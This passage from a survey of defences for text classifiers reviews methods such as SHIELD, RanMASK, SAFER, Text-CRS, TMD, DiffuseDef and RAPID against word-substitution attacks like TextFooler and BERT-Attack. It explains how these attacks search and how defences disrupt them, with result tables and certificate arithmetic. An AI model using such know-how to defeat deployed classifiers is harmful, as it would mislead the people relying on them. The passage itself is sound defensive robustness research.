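The setting β controls how much accuracy the developer trades for stability. For a convolutional network, each entry of M comes directly from the size of the network's weights, so the penalty takes little computation. The calculation is harder for a recurrent network and involves limits on each of its internal quantities. Training with the penalty cut the total from 10,475 to 4,010 for a convolutional network on IMDB and from 96.5 to 45.3 for a recurrent one.

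The table compares the accuracy (%) of GBM and other defences on IMDB. CNN is the convolutional network, and BiLSTM is a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions. PSO is an attack that takes substitute words from HowNet, a dictionary that breaks words into basic units of meaning. IBP is a training method designed for certification, and ATFL is adversarial training with a fast synonym attack.

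| Defence | CNN, unaltered | CNN, PWWS | CNN, PSO | BiLSTM, unaltered | BiLSTM, PWWS | BiLSTM, PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 89.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| IBP | 81.7 | 75.9 | 75.9 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 67.6 |
| ATFL | 85.0 | 63.6 | 64.7 | 85.1 | 72.2 | 74.0 |
| SEM | 87.6 | 62.2 | 61.5 | 86.8 | 61.9 | 62.2 |
| ASCC | 84.8 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 84.3 | 74.2 | 75.5 |
| GBM | 90.2 | 76.3 | 84.3 | 89.6 | 76.8 | 84.3 |

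Under PWWS, GBM's lead over the best alternative is only 0.4 points for the CNN and 2.6 for the BiLSTM. Bouri and Saoud attacked 1,000 texts, so the 0.4-point lead amounts to four reviews and could easily be chance. More impressively, GBM matches the strongest defences under attack without their loss of clean accuracy. On questions from Yahoo! Answers, it led by 3 to 7 points under every attack. It did less well with S4, a newer type of network for long sequences, which scored 49.4 per cent under PWWS and 42.6 under PSO on IMDB.

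Bouri and Saoud also report 90.6 per cent accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler for a BiLSTM that uses BERT's embeddings, compared with 45.3 per cent for FreeLB++. This comparison is less reliable because most of the rival figures, including the one for FreeLB++, match those that Li and colleagues published in 2021. Li and colleagues limited the attack, for example by capping the share of words changed at 10 per cent, while Bouri and Saoud used TextFooler's default settings. Bouri and Saoud also don't report the same BiLSTM's accuracy under TextFooler without the penalty, so it isn't clear how much of the 90.6 per cent is due to GBM.

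Their claim of certified robustness needs similar caution. The inequality above is a mathematical guarantee for the part of the network that M describes. But for the BiLSTM, they compute M only for the last step in each direction, while a change to an earlier word passes through many steps before it reaches the output. The 84.3 per cent they call certified accuracy is the same figure as the accuracy under the PSO attack in the table, and an attack's failure to flip a label doesn't prove that no other substitution could.

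### Knowing the attacker's candidate list

Dong and colleagues gave ASCC the same list of substitutes as the attack, so their results may overstate how well it protects against a real attacker. Li and colleagues tested this by training DNE and ASCC on AG News, once with the attacker's list and once with a different one. The figures are accuracy percentages for BERT classifiers.

| Defence | TextFooler, attacker's list | TextFooler, different list | TextBugger, attacker's list | TextBugger, different list |
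|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNE | 44.9 | 28.7 | 42.2 | 28.2 |
| ASCC | 39.0 | 28.2 | 44.2 | 37.0 |

Without a defence, accuracy under TextFooler was 19.1 per cent, so switching to a different list cut DNE's gain from 25.8 points to 9.6 and ASCC's from 19.9 to 9.1. Both lost more than half their gain even though the two lists overlapped considerably. About 70 per cent of the words in the defender's list also appeared in the attacker's, and for those words the attacker's list included 73 per cent of the defender's synonyms.

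An attacker has to preserve the meaning of the text, and English has a limited number of synonyms, so a defender could combine several thesauruses to cover most of what an attacker might use. But a longer list makes each hull larger and each SEM group broader. Zhou and colleagues found that even adding synonyms of synonyms slightly lowered clean accuracy. A longer list would also be of limited use against BERT-Attack, which has no fixed list.

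The objection doesn't apply to every trained defence.

| Method | What the developer has to choose | Needs a synonym list? |
|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | An attack to imitate | Yes, the one the attack uses |
| FreeLB and FreeLB++ | The length and number of steps, and for FreeLB a limit on δ | No |
| DNE and ASCC | The synonyms of every word | Yes |
| SEM | The groups of synonyms | Yes |
| GBM | The weight of the penalty | No |

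The methods without a list still make assumptions about the attacker. FreeLB++ and GBM assume that a substitute word's embedding is fairly close to the original's. This assumption fits TextFooler, which picks neighbours in an embedding space, better than it fits attacks that pick words by context, such as BERT-Attack. That may be why FreeLB++ gained nothing under BERT-Attack on AG News.

List-based methods have particular trouble with misspellings, because synonym lists don't include misspelled words such as "herat". Dong and colleagues leave such changes to spelling and grammar checkers, so a classifier trained with ASCC would still need a restoration step in front of it. Bouri and Saoud likewise limit GBM to substitutions that keep the number of words the same, so it doesn't cover attacks such as BAE when they insert new words.

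## Robustness enhancement by ensembles, random voting and certification

A retrained classifier still returns the same output each time it is given the same text, so an attacker can query it with two substitutes for a word, keep the more harmful one and build on that choice at the next word. A defender can disrupt this search by changing how the classifier reaches its output, for example by combining several predictors whose influence varies, or by classifying many random variations of the text and taking a vote. Voting can also support a proof that no change within a stated set would alter the label.

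### Several heads with shifting weights

Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *SHIELD*, examined 14 black-box attacks and found that 13 of them search by trial and error, as TextFooler does. This search works only if the scores from different queries are comparable, and the SHIELD defence makes them less comparable.

SHIELD keeps an already trained network except for its last layer, which turns the network's internal representation of a text into a score for each class. It replaces that layer with several small networks, called heads, which each produce their own class scores. Le and colleagues use five. The final score is

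score = (1/K) × (α₁w₁s₁ + α₂w₂s₂ + … + α_K w_K s_K)

Here K is the number of heads and s₁ is the first head's score. The weight w₁ measures how well that head suits this particular text, and a small trained layer calculates it from the text's representation and the heads' scores. The factor α₁ is the first head's share, which is partly random because SHIELD adds noise to the weights before converting them into positive shares that add up to 1. A temperature setting controls how even the shares are. At a low temperature, one head might get 0.94 and three others 0.03, 0.01 and 0.02.

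Changing a word therefore changes the heads' scores and their influence. Suppose an attacker is looking for a word to replace "contrived" in the negative film review, and the classifier has only two heads, A and B. The numbers below are invented, and the example averages probabilities to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Substitute | "Negative", head A | "Negative", head B | Result with equal weights | Shifting weights | Result |
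|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "engineered" | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.9 for A, 0.1 for B | 0.71 |
| "artificial" | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.1 for A, 0.9 for B | 0.82 |

The attacker would choose "artificial" if the weights were equal, but shifting weights make "engineered" look much better, so the attacker keeps a substitute that does less damage to the heads as a whole.

The shifts would have little effect if all the heads made similar predictions, so training rewards heads for relying on different features of the text, which it measures by comparing their gradients. Training also selects one, two or three hidden layers for each head. Under TextFooler, a RoBERTa classifier for film reviews was 6 per cent accurate without a defence, 13 per cent with random weights alone, 7 per cent with diverse heads alone and 39 per cent with both.

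Le and colleagues report that SHIELD improved average accuracy under the 14 attacks by 15 to 70 per cent in relative terms. The 70 per cent gain was for RoBERTa on film reviews, where accuracy rose 19 points, from 27 to 46 per cent. On a clickbait dataset, RoBERTa gained 22 points, from 68 to 90 per cent, but the relative gain was only 32 per cent because the starting accuracy was higher. Performance on unaltered text stayed about the same, and the heads added only about 8 per cent to BERT's parameters.

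SCPNA is the exception among the 14 attacks because it rephrases whole sentences using templates and doesn't search step by step. On film reviews, SHIELD gave almost no protection against it, and BERT's accuracy fell from 27 to 24 per cent. This is consistent with SHIELD working by disrupting an attack's search. Le and colleagues say that SHIELD makes no assumptions about the attack, but they chose its temperature by testing four values against TextFooler and DeepWordBug, two of the 14 attacks.

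### Voting on random parts of the text

A simpler way to vary the prediction is to show the classifier a different part of the text each time. *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest* (Rusert and Srinivasan, 2022) does this with Sample Shielding, which separately classifies 100 random samples, each containing 30 per cent of the text's words, and returns the most common label. Unlike the masking method of Li, Song and Qiu, it doesn't fill in the missing words. It needs no training or access to the classifier's weights, so it is one of the few enhancement methods that work with a rented classifier.

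Rusert and Srinivasan reason that attackers change few words, so most of the text is intact. But in a long review, almost every sample contains some altered words. TextFooler changes about 6 per cent of the words in an IMDB review, or 13 out of 215. The chance that a random sample of 30 per cent of the words misses all 13 is about 0.7¹³, or 1 per cent, and a typical sample contains about four of them. Voting probably helps because four altered words are often too few to flip the label.

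Samples can also consist of whole sentences, which suits BERT because it relies on context. On unaltered IMDB reviews, BERT was 91.5 per cent accurate with sentence samples and 86.8 per cent with word samples. Sentence sampling works poorly on news items because they have too few sentences. On AG News, a convolutional network attacked with TextFooler was 77.3 per cent accurate with word samples and 13.2 per cent with sentence samples.

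Rusert and Srinivasan assume that a website would notice hundreds of nearly identical texts, so in their main tests the attacker works on a private copy of the classifier and submits only the finished text to the site. TextFooler cut the accuracy of an undefended BERT on IMDB to 1 per cent. Word sampling raised it to 74.4 per cent when the attacker's copy lacked the defence. In a smaller test, with 100 reviews and 30 samples per vote, the attacker's copy included the defence and accuracy was 80 per cent.

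The attacker is less successful when it knows about the defence, which seems odd. Rusert and Srinivasan attribute this to the random votes, which give the attack misleading feedback. The attack also stops as soon as one set of samples produces the wrong label, and the website then draws a fresh set. When they measured accuracy on the attacker's own copy, before the fresh draw, it was only 18 per cent. That figure is closer to the accuracy to expect if an attacker queried the defended system directly.

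### From a vote to a proof

*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces RanMASK, which trains the classifier on randomly masked texts and then takes a vote over many randomly masked copies of the input. Since every selection of visible words is equally likely, a defender can calculate how many votes an attacker could change at most.

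Let h be the number of words in the text, k the number left visible in each masked copy, and d the number the attacker alters. If the original and altered texts are masked at the same positions and every altered word is hidden, the two masked copies are identical, so the classifier must give them the same label.

There are C(h, k) ways to choose k visible words out of h, and C(h − d, k) of them avoid all the altered words. The chance that a copy shows at least one altered word is therefore

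Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

In the worst case, all of these copies vote for the correct class before the attack and for another class afterwards. The correct class then loses a share Δ of the votes, and it can't lose more. If its share on the original text is at least p, it keeps its majority as long as

p − Δ > 0.5

If each copy of a 20-word text leaves two words visible, there are C(20, 2) = 190 possible copies. In this example, the correct class has at least 85 per cent of the vote.

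| Altered words | Copies that hide them all | Δ | Lowest possible share after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 171 | 0.100 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 153 | 0.195 | 0.655 |
| 3 | 136 | 0.284 | 0.566 |
| 4 | 120 | 0.368 | 0.482 |

The class keeps its majority when three words are altered, whatever the attacker writes. The bound no longer guarantees this for four altered words, but the label may well stay correct because the classifier will still correctly label some copies that show an altered word.

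The argument also works in reverse, which matters because the defender doesn't know whether an incoming text has been altered. If a class gets at least 85 per cent of the vote on the received text, every text within three changes of it gets the same label, including the original if the attacker made at most three changes.

For a 20-word text, the defender could classify all 190 copies. Longer texts have far too many copies to classify, so RanMASK takes a random sample and uses a standard statistical formula, the Clopper–Pearson bound, to allow for sampling error. If the classifier assigns 4,300 of 5,000 sampled copies to a class, the observed share for that class is 0.86, and the defender can be 95 per cent confident that the true share is at least 0.85.

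Zeng and colleagues refine the certificate by noting that a class can't lose a vote it never had. Let β be the proportion of copies showing an altered position that voted for the class before the attack. The most it can lose is βΔ, so the condition becomes

p − βΔ > 0.5

With β = 0.85, four changes leave at least 0.85 − 0.85 × 0.368 = 0.537, so the refined certificate covers one more change than the basic one (β = 1).

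β depends on which words the attacker alters. Zeng and colleagues estimate it for random positions, find that it is very close to the class's overall vote share, and use that share in its place. But an attacker doesn't choose at random. If "contrived" is the strongest sign that a review is negative, copies that show it will be classified as negative more often than average, so β will be higher than the estimate when the attacker alters that word. The refined certificate is therefore reliable for typical positions but not necessarily for the worst ones, while the basic certificate holds for any positions. The difference can be fairly small. For a 44-word news item with four words visible, certifying five changes requires a vote share of about 0.83 with the refinement and 0.89 without it.

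The table shows Zeng and colleagues' results for RoBERTa classifiers with the refined certificate. The certified number is the largest number of altered words for which the certificate covers at least half of all test texts, counting misclassified texts as not covered.

| Words masked | AG News, clean accuracy | AG News, certified number | SST-2, clean accuracy | SST-2, certified number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
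| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 84.3% | 1 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | None |

Masking more words makes an altered word less likely to remain visible, but it also leaves the classifier fewer words to use. A news item usually has several words that reveal its topic, so four visible words are often enough to classify it. The sentiment of a short film-review passage may depend on a single word such as "love", and if most copies hide that word, most votes are guesses.

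A restoration method can use the same argument. In *MaskPure* (2024), a language model refills the masks before the classifier votes. If a mask hides an altered word, the language model doesn't receive that word either, so the counting still works. At a masking rate of 60 per cent on AG News, the certified number was two, the same as RanMASK's. *RobustMask* (2025) applied random masking to models that rank documents, where an attacker alters a text to change its position in the results.

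### Certificates for a list of synonyms

RanMASK assumes an attacker can replace a word with anything, while earlier certificates assumed a known list of synonyms. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) credits two methods from 2019 with the first certificates against word substitution. Both use interval bound propagation (IBP), which starts with the word embeddings and calculates, layer by layer, the range of values that each number in the network could take if the attacker chose any of the listed synonyms. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest for every other class, no combination of these synonyms can change the label.

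The ranges are safe but often too wide. In the invented embedding used earlier, "contrived" is at (0, 0), "engineered" at (4, 0) and "artificial" at (0, 4). IBP bounds each number separately, so both can range from 0 to 4. Suppose the score for "positive" is one-tenth of the sum of the two numbers, and "negative" always scores 0.6. The three real words give "positive" scores of 0, 0.4 and 0.4, so none of them flips the label. But IBP's ranges also include (4, 4), where "positive" would score 0.8, so IBP can't certify the review.

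This excess tends to grow at each layer of a deep network, so Zeng and colleagues consider IBP hard to apply to models as large as BERT. IBP also needs one embedding for each whole word, but BERT and many other models read word fragments or single characters. Goyal and colleagues point out this limitation too.

SAFER avoids both problems by voting. For each copy of the text, it replaces every word with a random choice from a set of up to 100 related words, which it finds by following chains of synonyms. The certificate depends on how far these sets overlap. If "contrived" and "engineered" have the same set, both versions of the review produce the same random copies, and the attacker gains nothing from the substitution. If the sets share 95 of their 100 words, the overlap is 0.95. Overlaps for several words multiply, and no class's vote share can change by more than

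q = 1 − (overlap₁ × overlap₂ × …)

The correct class could lose q while the second-place class gains q, so its lead must be greater than 2q. For example, with two altered words and overlaps of 0.95 and 0.90, q is 1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 0.145, so the lead must be greater than 0.29.

Ye and colleagues let the attacker replace every word at once. Certifying a 215-word review can still be possible because, when a chain of synonyms contains no more than 100 words, all its members share the same set and their overlap is exactly 1. Even overlaps of 0.95 would multiply to almost zero over 215 words. Set size therefore matters a great deal, as these results for a convolutional network on IMDB show.

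| Largest set of related words | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Certified accuracy is the share of texts that the system both labels correctly and certifies. With very large sets, SAFER certifies nearly all its correct answers but gets fewer answers right, because the random copies differ too much in meaning from the original. SEM has a similar problem when its synonym groups are too broad.

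SAFER reached a certified accuracy of 87.35 per cent on IMDB with BERT, while the two IBP methods reached 79.7 and 78.7 per cent with a convolutional network. Ye and colleagues conclude that BERT with SAFER must keep an accuracy of at least 87.35 per cent under TextFooler, which cut undefended BERT to 20.1 per cent. That follows only if TextFooler chooses substitutes from SAFER's synonym list, whose words must have a similarity of at least 0.8. The original TextFooler accepts words with a similarity above 0.7, so it can choose substitutes the certificate doesn't cover.

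### Insertions, deletions and changes of order

SAFER and RanMASK assume that the text keeps the same number of words in the same order. An attack such as BAE can insert a word, which shifts every later word by one position. If the defender compares the original and attacked texts position by position, a single insertion near the beginning looks like a change to almost every word.

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) keeps the words and their positions in separate tables. It treats an insertion as a new word added at the end of the text followed by a change of order, and a deletion as a blanked word that moves to the end. It then takes a vote over copies of the text with random changes to the words, the positions or both.

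| Attacker's operation | Random changes in each copy | What the certificate limits |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Synonyms, with close ones more likely than distant ones | How far down the words' synonym lists the attacker goes, in total |
| Reordering | Shuffling within random groups of words | The total number of places that words move |
| Insertion | Shuffling, and random noise added to the embeddings | The movement, and the distance between the new embeddings and those they replace |
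| Deletion | Shuffling, and blanking words at random | The movement, and the number of words removed |

Each certificate has a radius, which is the largest change it covers. For reordering, the formula is

radius = λ × (p_A − p_B)

where λ sets how widely the words are shuffled, and p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the leading class and the runner-up. If λ is 40 and the shares are 0.90 and 0.05, the radius is 34. Swapping two words that are ten places apart moves each of them by ten, a total of 20, so the certificate covers it. Two such swaps add up to 40, which is beyond the radius.

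For insertions, the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the limit on the change to the embeddings is

radius = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Shares of 0.90 and 0.10 correspond to 1.28 and −1.28, so with σ = 1 the radius is 1.28. More noise increases the radius if the vote shares stay the same, but it also makes the copies harder to classify. With σ = 1.5, a BERT classifier for IMDB reached 50 per cent accuracy, no better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues raised this to 84 per cent by training the classifier on mild noise first.

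With Text-CRS at the lowest noise level, BERT's certified accuracy on IMDB was 89.6 per cent for substitution, 92.2 for reordering, 90.8 for insertion and 91.4 for deletion. In the same substitution test, SAFER scored 86.4 per cent and CISS, which combines IBP with random voting, 84.8. At the highest noise level on IMDB, CISS outperformed Text-CRS by 84.0 to 78.8 per cent, although Zhang and colleagues, who report these results, state that Text-CRS was more accurate in every setting.

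They also claim an improvement of 64 per cent over earlier methods across five attacks. That figure seems to include a zero for SAFER and CISS on every operation they can't certify. The gap is smaller in ordinary accuracy on the attacked texts. When an attack reordered the words of AG News items, for example, SAFER with BERT still classified 86.8 per cent correctly, compared with a certified accuracy of 87.6 per cent for Text-CRS.

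### What a certificate covers

A certificate covers every change in its stated set, including those no existing attack would find. Its value depends on whether real attackers stay within that set.

| Method | Changes covered | Changes not covered |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | Any combination of listed synonyms | Unlisted words and misspellings |
| SAFER | Any combination of listed synonyms | Unlisted words and misspellings |
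| RanMASK | Any replacement of up to d words, including misspellings | Replacement of more words, insertions and deletions |
| Text-CRS | The four operations, up to the radius for each | Larger changes |

Small details can put an attack outside the set of changes that a certificate covers. RanMASK's certificate covers "fo0lish" for "foolish", but TextBugger can also put a space inside a word, which turns one word into two. The certified number of altered words is also small compared with the number attackers change. Sample Shielding has no certificate, but the basic masking formula would apply to it. For a 215-word review with 30 per cent of the words visible, Δ, the probability that a sample includes an altered word, is 0.30 for one altered word and 0.51 for two. Even a unanimous vote could therefore guarantee the label against only one altered word, while TextFooler changes about 13. The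 vote may still withstand all 13 changes, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

RanMASK's set can also be too broad. The count behind Δ doesn't depend on meaning, so a certificate for one changed word also covers replacing "good" with "bad". In a short review, that change should alter the label, so a classifier that correctly changes its prediction can't have a certificate for that review. This limits how many words any accurate classifier could certify on short texts like those in SST-2.

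A certificate also applies only to the exact procedure it describes. Zeng and colleagues used 5,000 copies to certify a text but only 100 per prediction when they tested RanMASK against attacks. If an attack reduces the correct class's true share to 0.566, as in the three-word example, a vote over 100 copies will fail to give that class a majority about one time in ten. For SST-2, they also tested a version that more often masks words to which a language model assigns low probability. This raised accuracy under TextFooler from 12.9 to 23.4 per cent, but the certificate no longer applies because it requires every word to be equally likely to be masked.

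Certified accuracies from different papers are hard to compare. On Amazon reviews, Ye and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 24.9 per cent for SAFER with a convolutional network, while Zhang and colleagues report 82.8 per cent for SAFER with a recurrent one. Besides the classifiers, the amount of change allowed also differs. Ye and colleagues let the attacker replace every word, whereas Zhang and colleagues appear to count a text as certified at any radius above zero in their main results. In their plots, certified accuracy falls as the radius grows, then drops abruptly to zero.

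Comparing certified accuracy with accuracy under attack is even more misleading. Certified accuracy is a minimum for all the changes in a set, while accuracy under attack shows only how many texts one search failed to break, and a better search might break more. The permitted changes usually differ as well. On AG News, RanMASK certifies at least half of the texts against five altered words, and its accuracy under TextFooler is 55.1 per cent. The similarity between these figures is misleading because TextFooler isn't limited to five words, and some of its failures may come from voting hampering its search. When RanMASK averaged the classifier's scores instead of counting votes, accuracy under the same attack was 42.7 per cent.

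## Defences that belong partly to both families

Defences either change the text or change how it is classified. A spelling corrector belongs to the first family and a retrained classifier to the second. Some defences are harder to place, such as one that repairs the classifier's internal representation of the text, or one that both rewrites the text and retrains the classifier. It helps to describe these by what the defender changes (the text, its internal representation, the classifier's weights or the rule that picks the label) and by whether the classifier needs retraining.

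### Repairing the representation

A classifier such as BERT works in two stages. An encoder e turns the text x into a list of numbers, h = e(x), and a small final layer c turns those numbers into a probability for each label. An attack succeeds only if it moves h far enough for c to prefer another label. A defender can therefore leave the attacker's words alone and move h back:

label = c(R(e(x′)))

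Here R is the repair. Numbers can change by any amount, so R doesn't have to find a real word that fits the sentence.

*Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Nguyen and Luu, 2022) presents a repair of this type, called TMD. Nguyen and Luu found that the embeddings of normal texts occupy a small region of the embedding space, called a manifold, and that those of adversarial texts tend to fall outside it. TMD learns this manifold and moves every incoming embedding onto it.

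To learn the region, TMD trains a generator to produce artificial embeddings that a second network can't tell from real ones. The embeddings of normal texts form separate clusters, which is a problem for an ordinary generator. It is a continuous function of its random input, so its outputs form one connected region and fill the gaps between clusters. Nguyen and Luu therefore give their generator G a cluster number as well as random numbers z. In use, TMD takes three steps:

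1. A trained network estimates which cluster the incoming embedding t belongs to.
2. G produces several candidate embeddings from that cluster, each from a different random z.
3. TMD passes the candidate closest to t to the final layer.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the doctored film review's embedding was (2.0, 1.5). If G produced (1.2, 1.6), (2.6, 0.3) and (0.4, 2.1), their distances from the review would be 0.81, 1.34 and 1.71, and the final layer would receive the closest, (1.2, 1.6). This works only if the attack hasn't moved the review too far. If TMD assigns a negative review to a cluster of positive ones, the repair will reinforce the wrong label.

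On AG News, TMD raised a BERT classifier's accuracy from 27.9 to 50.0 per cent under TextFooler and from 39.2 to 70.0 per cent under PWWS. Nguyen and Luu say it consistently outperforms earlier defences, and it came first in 23 of their 27 combinations of model, dataset and attack, but some of the exceptions are large. On IMDB under PWWS, a classifier built on XLNet, another pretrained language model, scored 25.3 per cent with TMD and 42.9 per cent with DNE, the method that trains on random blends of synonyms.

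Like restoration, TMD tries to undo what the attacker did, but it never changes the text. It needs no attacked texts for training, and the projection itself doesn't require retraining the classifier. However, the defender needs access to the encoder's output, which a company that rents its classifier usually can't get.

### Removing noise in steps

TMD replaces an embedding in one step. *DiffuseDef* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) instead cleans the embedding gradually with a diffusion model, a type of model that learns to remove random noise and is best known for generating images. Few researchers have tried this on text. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) lists only three diffusion-based defences for text classifiers.

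DiffuseDef starts with an adversarially trained classifier, for example one trained with FreeLB++, and freezes its weights. It then adds noise to the representations of ordinary training texts and trains one extra layer to predict that noise. At noise level t, the noisy representation is

h_t = √ᾱ_t × h + √(1 − ᾱ_t) × ε

where ε is random noise from a standard bell curve. The setting ᾱ_t starts just below 1 and falls as t rises, so higher levels contain more noise and less of h. The layer's error is the squared distance between the real noise and its prediction.

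DiffuseDef encodes each incoming text once as h, makes ten copies of h and adds a single step of noise to each copy. The extra layer then removes a little predicted noise from each copy five times. The final layer receives the average of the ten results.

The added noise is tiny. At the first level ᾱ is 0.9999, so a value of 0.80 with a noise draw of 1.5 becomes 0.99995 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 1.5 = 0.815. But the defender adds one step of noise and the layer removes five, so the layer also removes part of the attacked representation as if it were noise.

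The table shows how accuracy on AG News, in per cent, depends on each part.

| System | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| FreeLB++ alone | 54.7 | 44.6 |
| FreeLB++, averaging without noise removal | 57.1 | 47.7 |
| FreeLB++, noise removal on a single copy | 64.2 | 54.9 |
| Full DiffuseDef | 84.5 | 84.6 |
| DiffuseDef without adversarial training | 80.3 | 80.5 |

Averaging does little by itself, probably because random noise around h averages out to almost h. Noise removal alone adds about ten points. Together they raise accuracy by 30 points under TextFooler and 40 under BERT-Attack, while clean accuracy drops only from 95.0 to 94.8 per cent. Adversarial training, the only part that changes the classifier's weights, contributes least.

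Only part of these gains comes from repair. DiffuseDef reduced the average distance between the representations of an original text and its attacked version only from 12.5, with FreeLB++, to 10.7. Li and colleagues also point to DiffuseDef's randomness, which adds noise to the scores an attacker uses to find influential words. TextFooler needed an average of 877 queries against DiffuseDef, compared with 426 against FreeLB++. DiffuseDef therefore seems to protect the classifier partly by repairing representations and partly by disrupting the attacker's search, as random voting does.

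### Moving only the unusual embeddings

TMD and DiffuseDef process every text, attacked or not. *Breaking the Adversarial Robustness-Performance Trade-off in Text Classification via Manifold Purification* (Dang and Ma, 2026), an AAAI conference paper, presents MC²F, which corrects only embeddings that look unusual. One module uses a continuous normalising flow to learn how densely clean texts fill each part of the embedding space. This type of model gradually reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one and can calculate the density at any point. If a text's embedding lies where clean texts are rare, a second module moves it along the shortest path back to the region learned from clean texts.

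Dang and Ma tested MC²F on three text classification datasets under several attacks. They claim that it is the most robust method to date and that it preserves accuracy on clean text, even raising it modestly. Preserved accuracy is plausible because an ordinary text that isn't flagged reaches the final layer unchanged. Accuracy could also rise if the classifier had been getting some unusual but unattacked texts wrong.

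Preserving clean accuracy is less new than the paper's title implies. In 2022, TMD changed clean accuracy by no more than about 0.2 points on any of nine model-dataset combinations, so a later method of this type has more room to improve accuracy under attack than clean accuracy.

### Removing what the words have in common

PuRe, short for "purified representation", takes something out of the representation without estimating what the original text looked like. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, start from the encoder's final output, a table X with one row of numbers per word or word fragment. They find the direction v₁ along which the rows are largest overall, the first principal component, and remove it:

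X ← X − (Xv₁)v₁ᵀ

Suppose a text has three words with the rows (4, 1), (4, −1) and (2, 0). The dominant direction is (1, 0), since all three words have a large first number. Removing it sets every first number to zero and leaves the second numbers unchanged, giving (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0). PuRe then combines these rows into one representation of the whole text and classifies it.

Wang and colleagues hypothesize that PuRe works because a few dominant directions in the representation make it easy for an attacker to move an input across the boundary between two labels, and spreading the representation more evenly removes this weakness. They report better robustness on most of their eight datasets, with clean accuracy close to that of other methods. However, clean accuracy fell sharply when they removed more than one component.

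PuRe needs no attacked texts and adds no trainable weights, but the developer has to fine-tune the whole model with the removal step included, so that the final layer learns to work without the removed component. This makes PuRe closer to robustness enhancement than TMD is, despite its name. PuRe recalculates v₁ for every text but doesn't try to reverse a particular attack.

### Changing the text and retraining the classifier

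Other methods alter the words and also train the classifier to cope with the result. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice* (Bao, Wang and Zhao, 2021) presents ADFAR, which gives the classifier a second output that estimates whether the text has been attacked. If this output detects no attack, ADFAR keeps the ordinary label. Otherwise, it replaces some of the words and classifies the text again.

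ADFAR's replacement step resembles FGWS, which swaps rare words for common synonyms, but it adds randomness. ADFAR selects 30 per cent of the words, taking rare ones first and choosing the rest at random. For each selected word, it finds the 20 nearest synonyms, keeps the ten most frequent and picks one of these at random. An attacker who sends the same text twice may therefore get different scores.

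The classifier trains on original texts, TextFooler's altered versions, and versions of both with random substitutions. The detector trains on only the first two. Bao and colleagues added the parts one at a time to a BERT classifier and measured its accuracy, in per cent, on unaltered texts and under TextFooler attack.

| System | MR, unaltered | MR, attacked | SST-2, unaltered | SST-2, attacked |
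|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2 | 16.9 | 93.1 | 39.8 |
| With adversarial training | 85.6 | 34.6 | 92.6 | 48.8 |
| With random substitution as well | 85.0 | 72.8 | 90.6 | 82.6 |
| With the detector as well | 86.6 | 66.0 | 92.3 | 73.8 |

Most of the protection comes from changing the text. The detector restores accuracy on clean texts by leaving ordinary texts unchanged, but it lowers accuracy under attack by 7 to 9 points. It caught 84 per cent of attacked texts on MR and 90 per cent on SST-2, and those it missed kept their harmful words.

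RAPID, Yang and Li's method, also combines a detector with a retrained classifier, but it repairs flagged texts by attacking them. Yang and Li run BAE, PWWS and TextFooler on the training texts, then train one model to label both ordinary and attacked texts and to tell the two apart.

When the detector flags a text, RAPID treats the current label as wrong and runs the PWWS attack on the text to change it. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker changes "exploration" to "investigation" in a favourable sentence about "the most intriguing exploration of alienation". RAPID leaves "investigation" in place and replaces "intriguing" with "interesting", which restores the correct label. RAPID makes three such versions of the text, compares their internal representations and uses the label of the one most similar to the others.

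Yang and Li report repair accuracy of up to 99.9 per cent, but only for texts that the detector has flagged. The table gives their results, in per cent, for BERT under TextFooler.

| Dataset | Labels | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after attack | Attacked texts detected | Detected texts repaired | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 2 | 94.2 | 21.8 | 93.9 | 99.99 | 94.0 |
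| SST-2 | 2 | 91.7 | 16.2 | 94.0 | 99.9 | 89.7 |
| AG News | 4 | 94.3 | 50.5 | 90.3 | 96.8 | 92.1 |
| Yahoo! Answers | 10 | 76.5 | 13.6 | 87.5 | 93.5 | 70.5 |

The last column covers the whole test set, so it is a better measure of what a defender would gain. Its values are still high, and close to clean accuracy on three of the four datasets.

The method almost guarantees a near-perfect repair rate when there are only two labels, because flipping a wrong label always corrects it. The rate is lower with more labels. RAPID also shares the risk of simply switching a flagged text's label, which introduces an error whenever the classifier had been right.

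Yang and Li argue that RAPID repairs a text's meaning, because the classifier's internal representation of the repaired text is closer to that of the original. But this representation partly reflects the label the classifier will output, so restoring the original label would bring the two representations closer even if the wording had moved further from the original.

The detector is also the weak point against attacks that were not used in training. Yang and Li tested RAPID on one such attack, CLARE, which uses a language model to fit its changes to the context. On Amazon reviews, the detector caught 60.4 per cent of CLARE's texts, and accuracy after repair was 62.9 per cent, 31 percentage points lower than under TextFooler.

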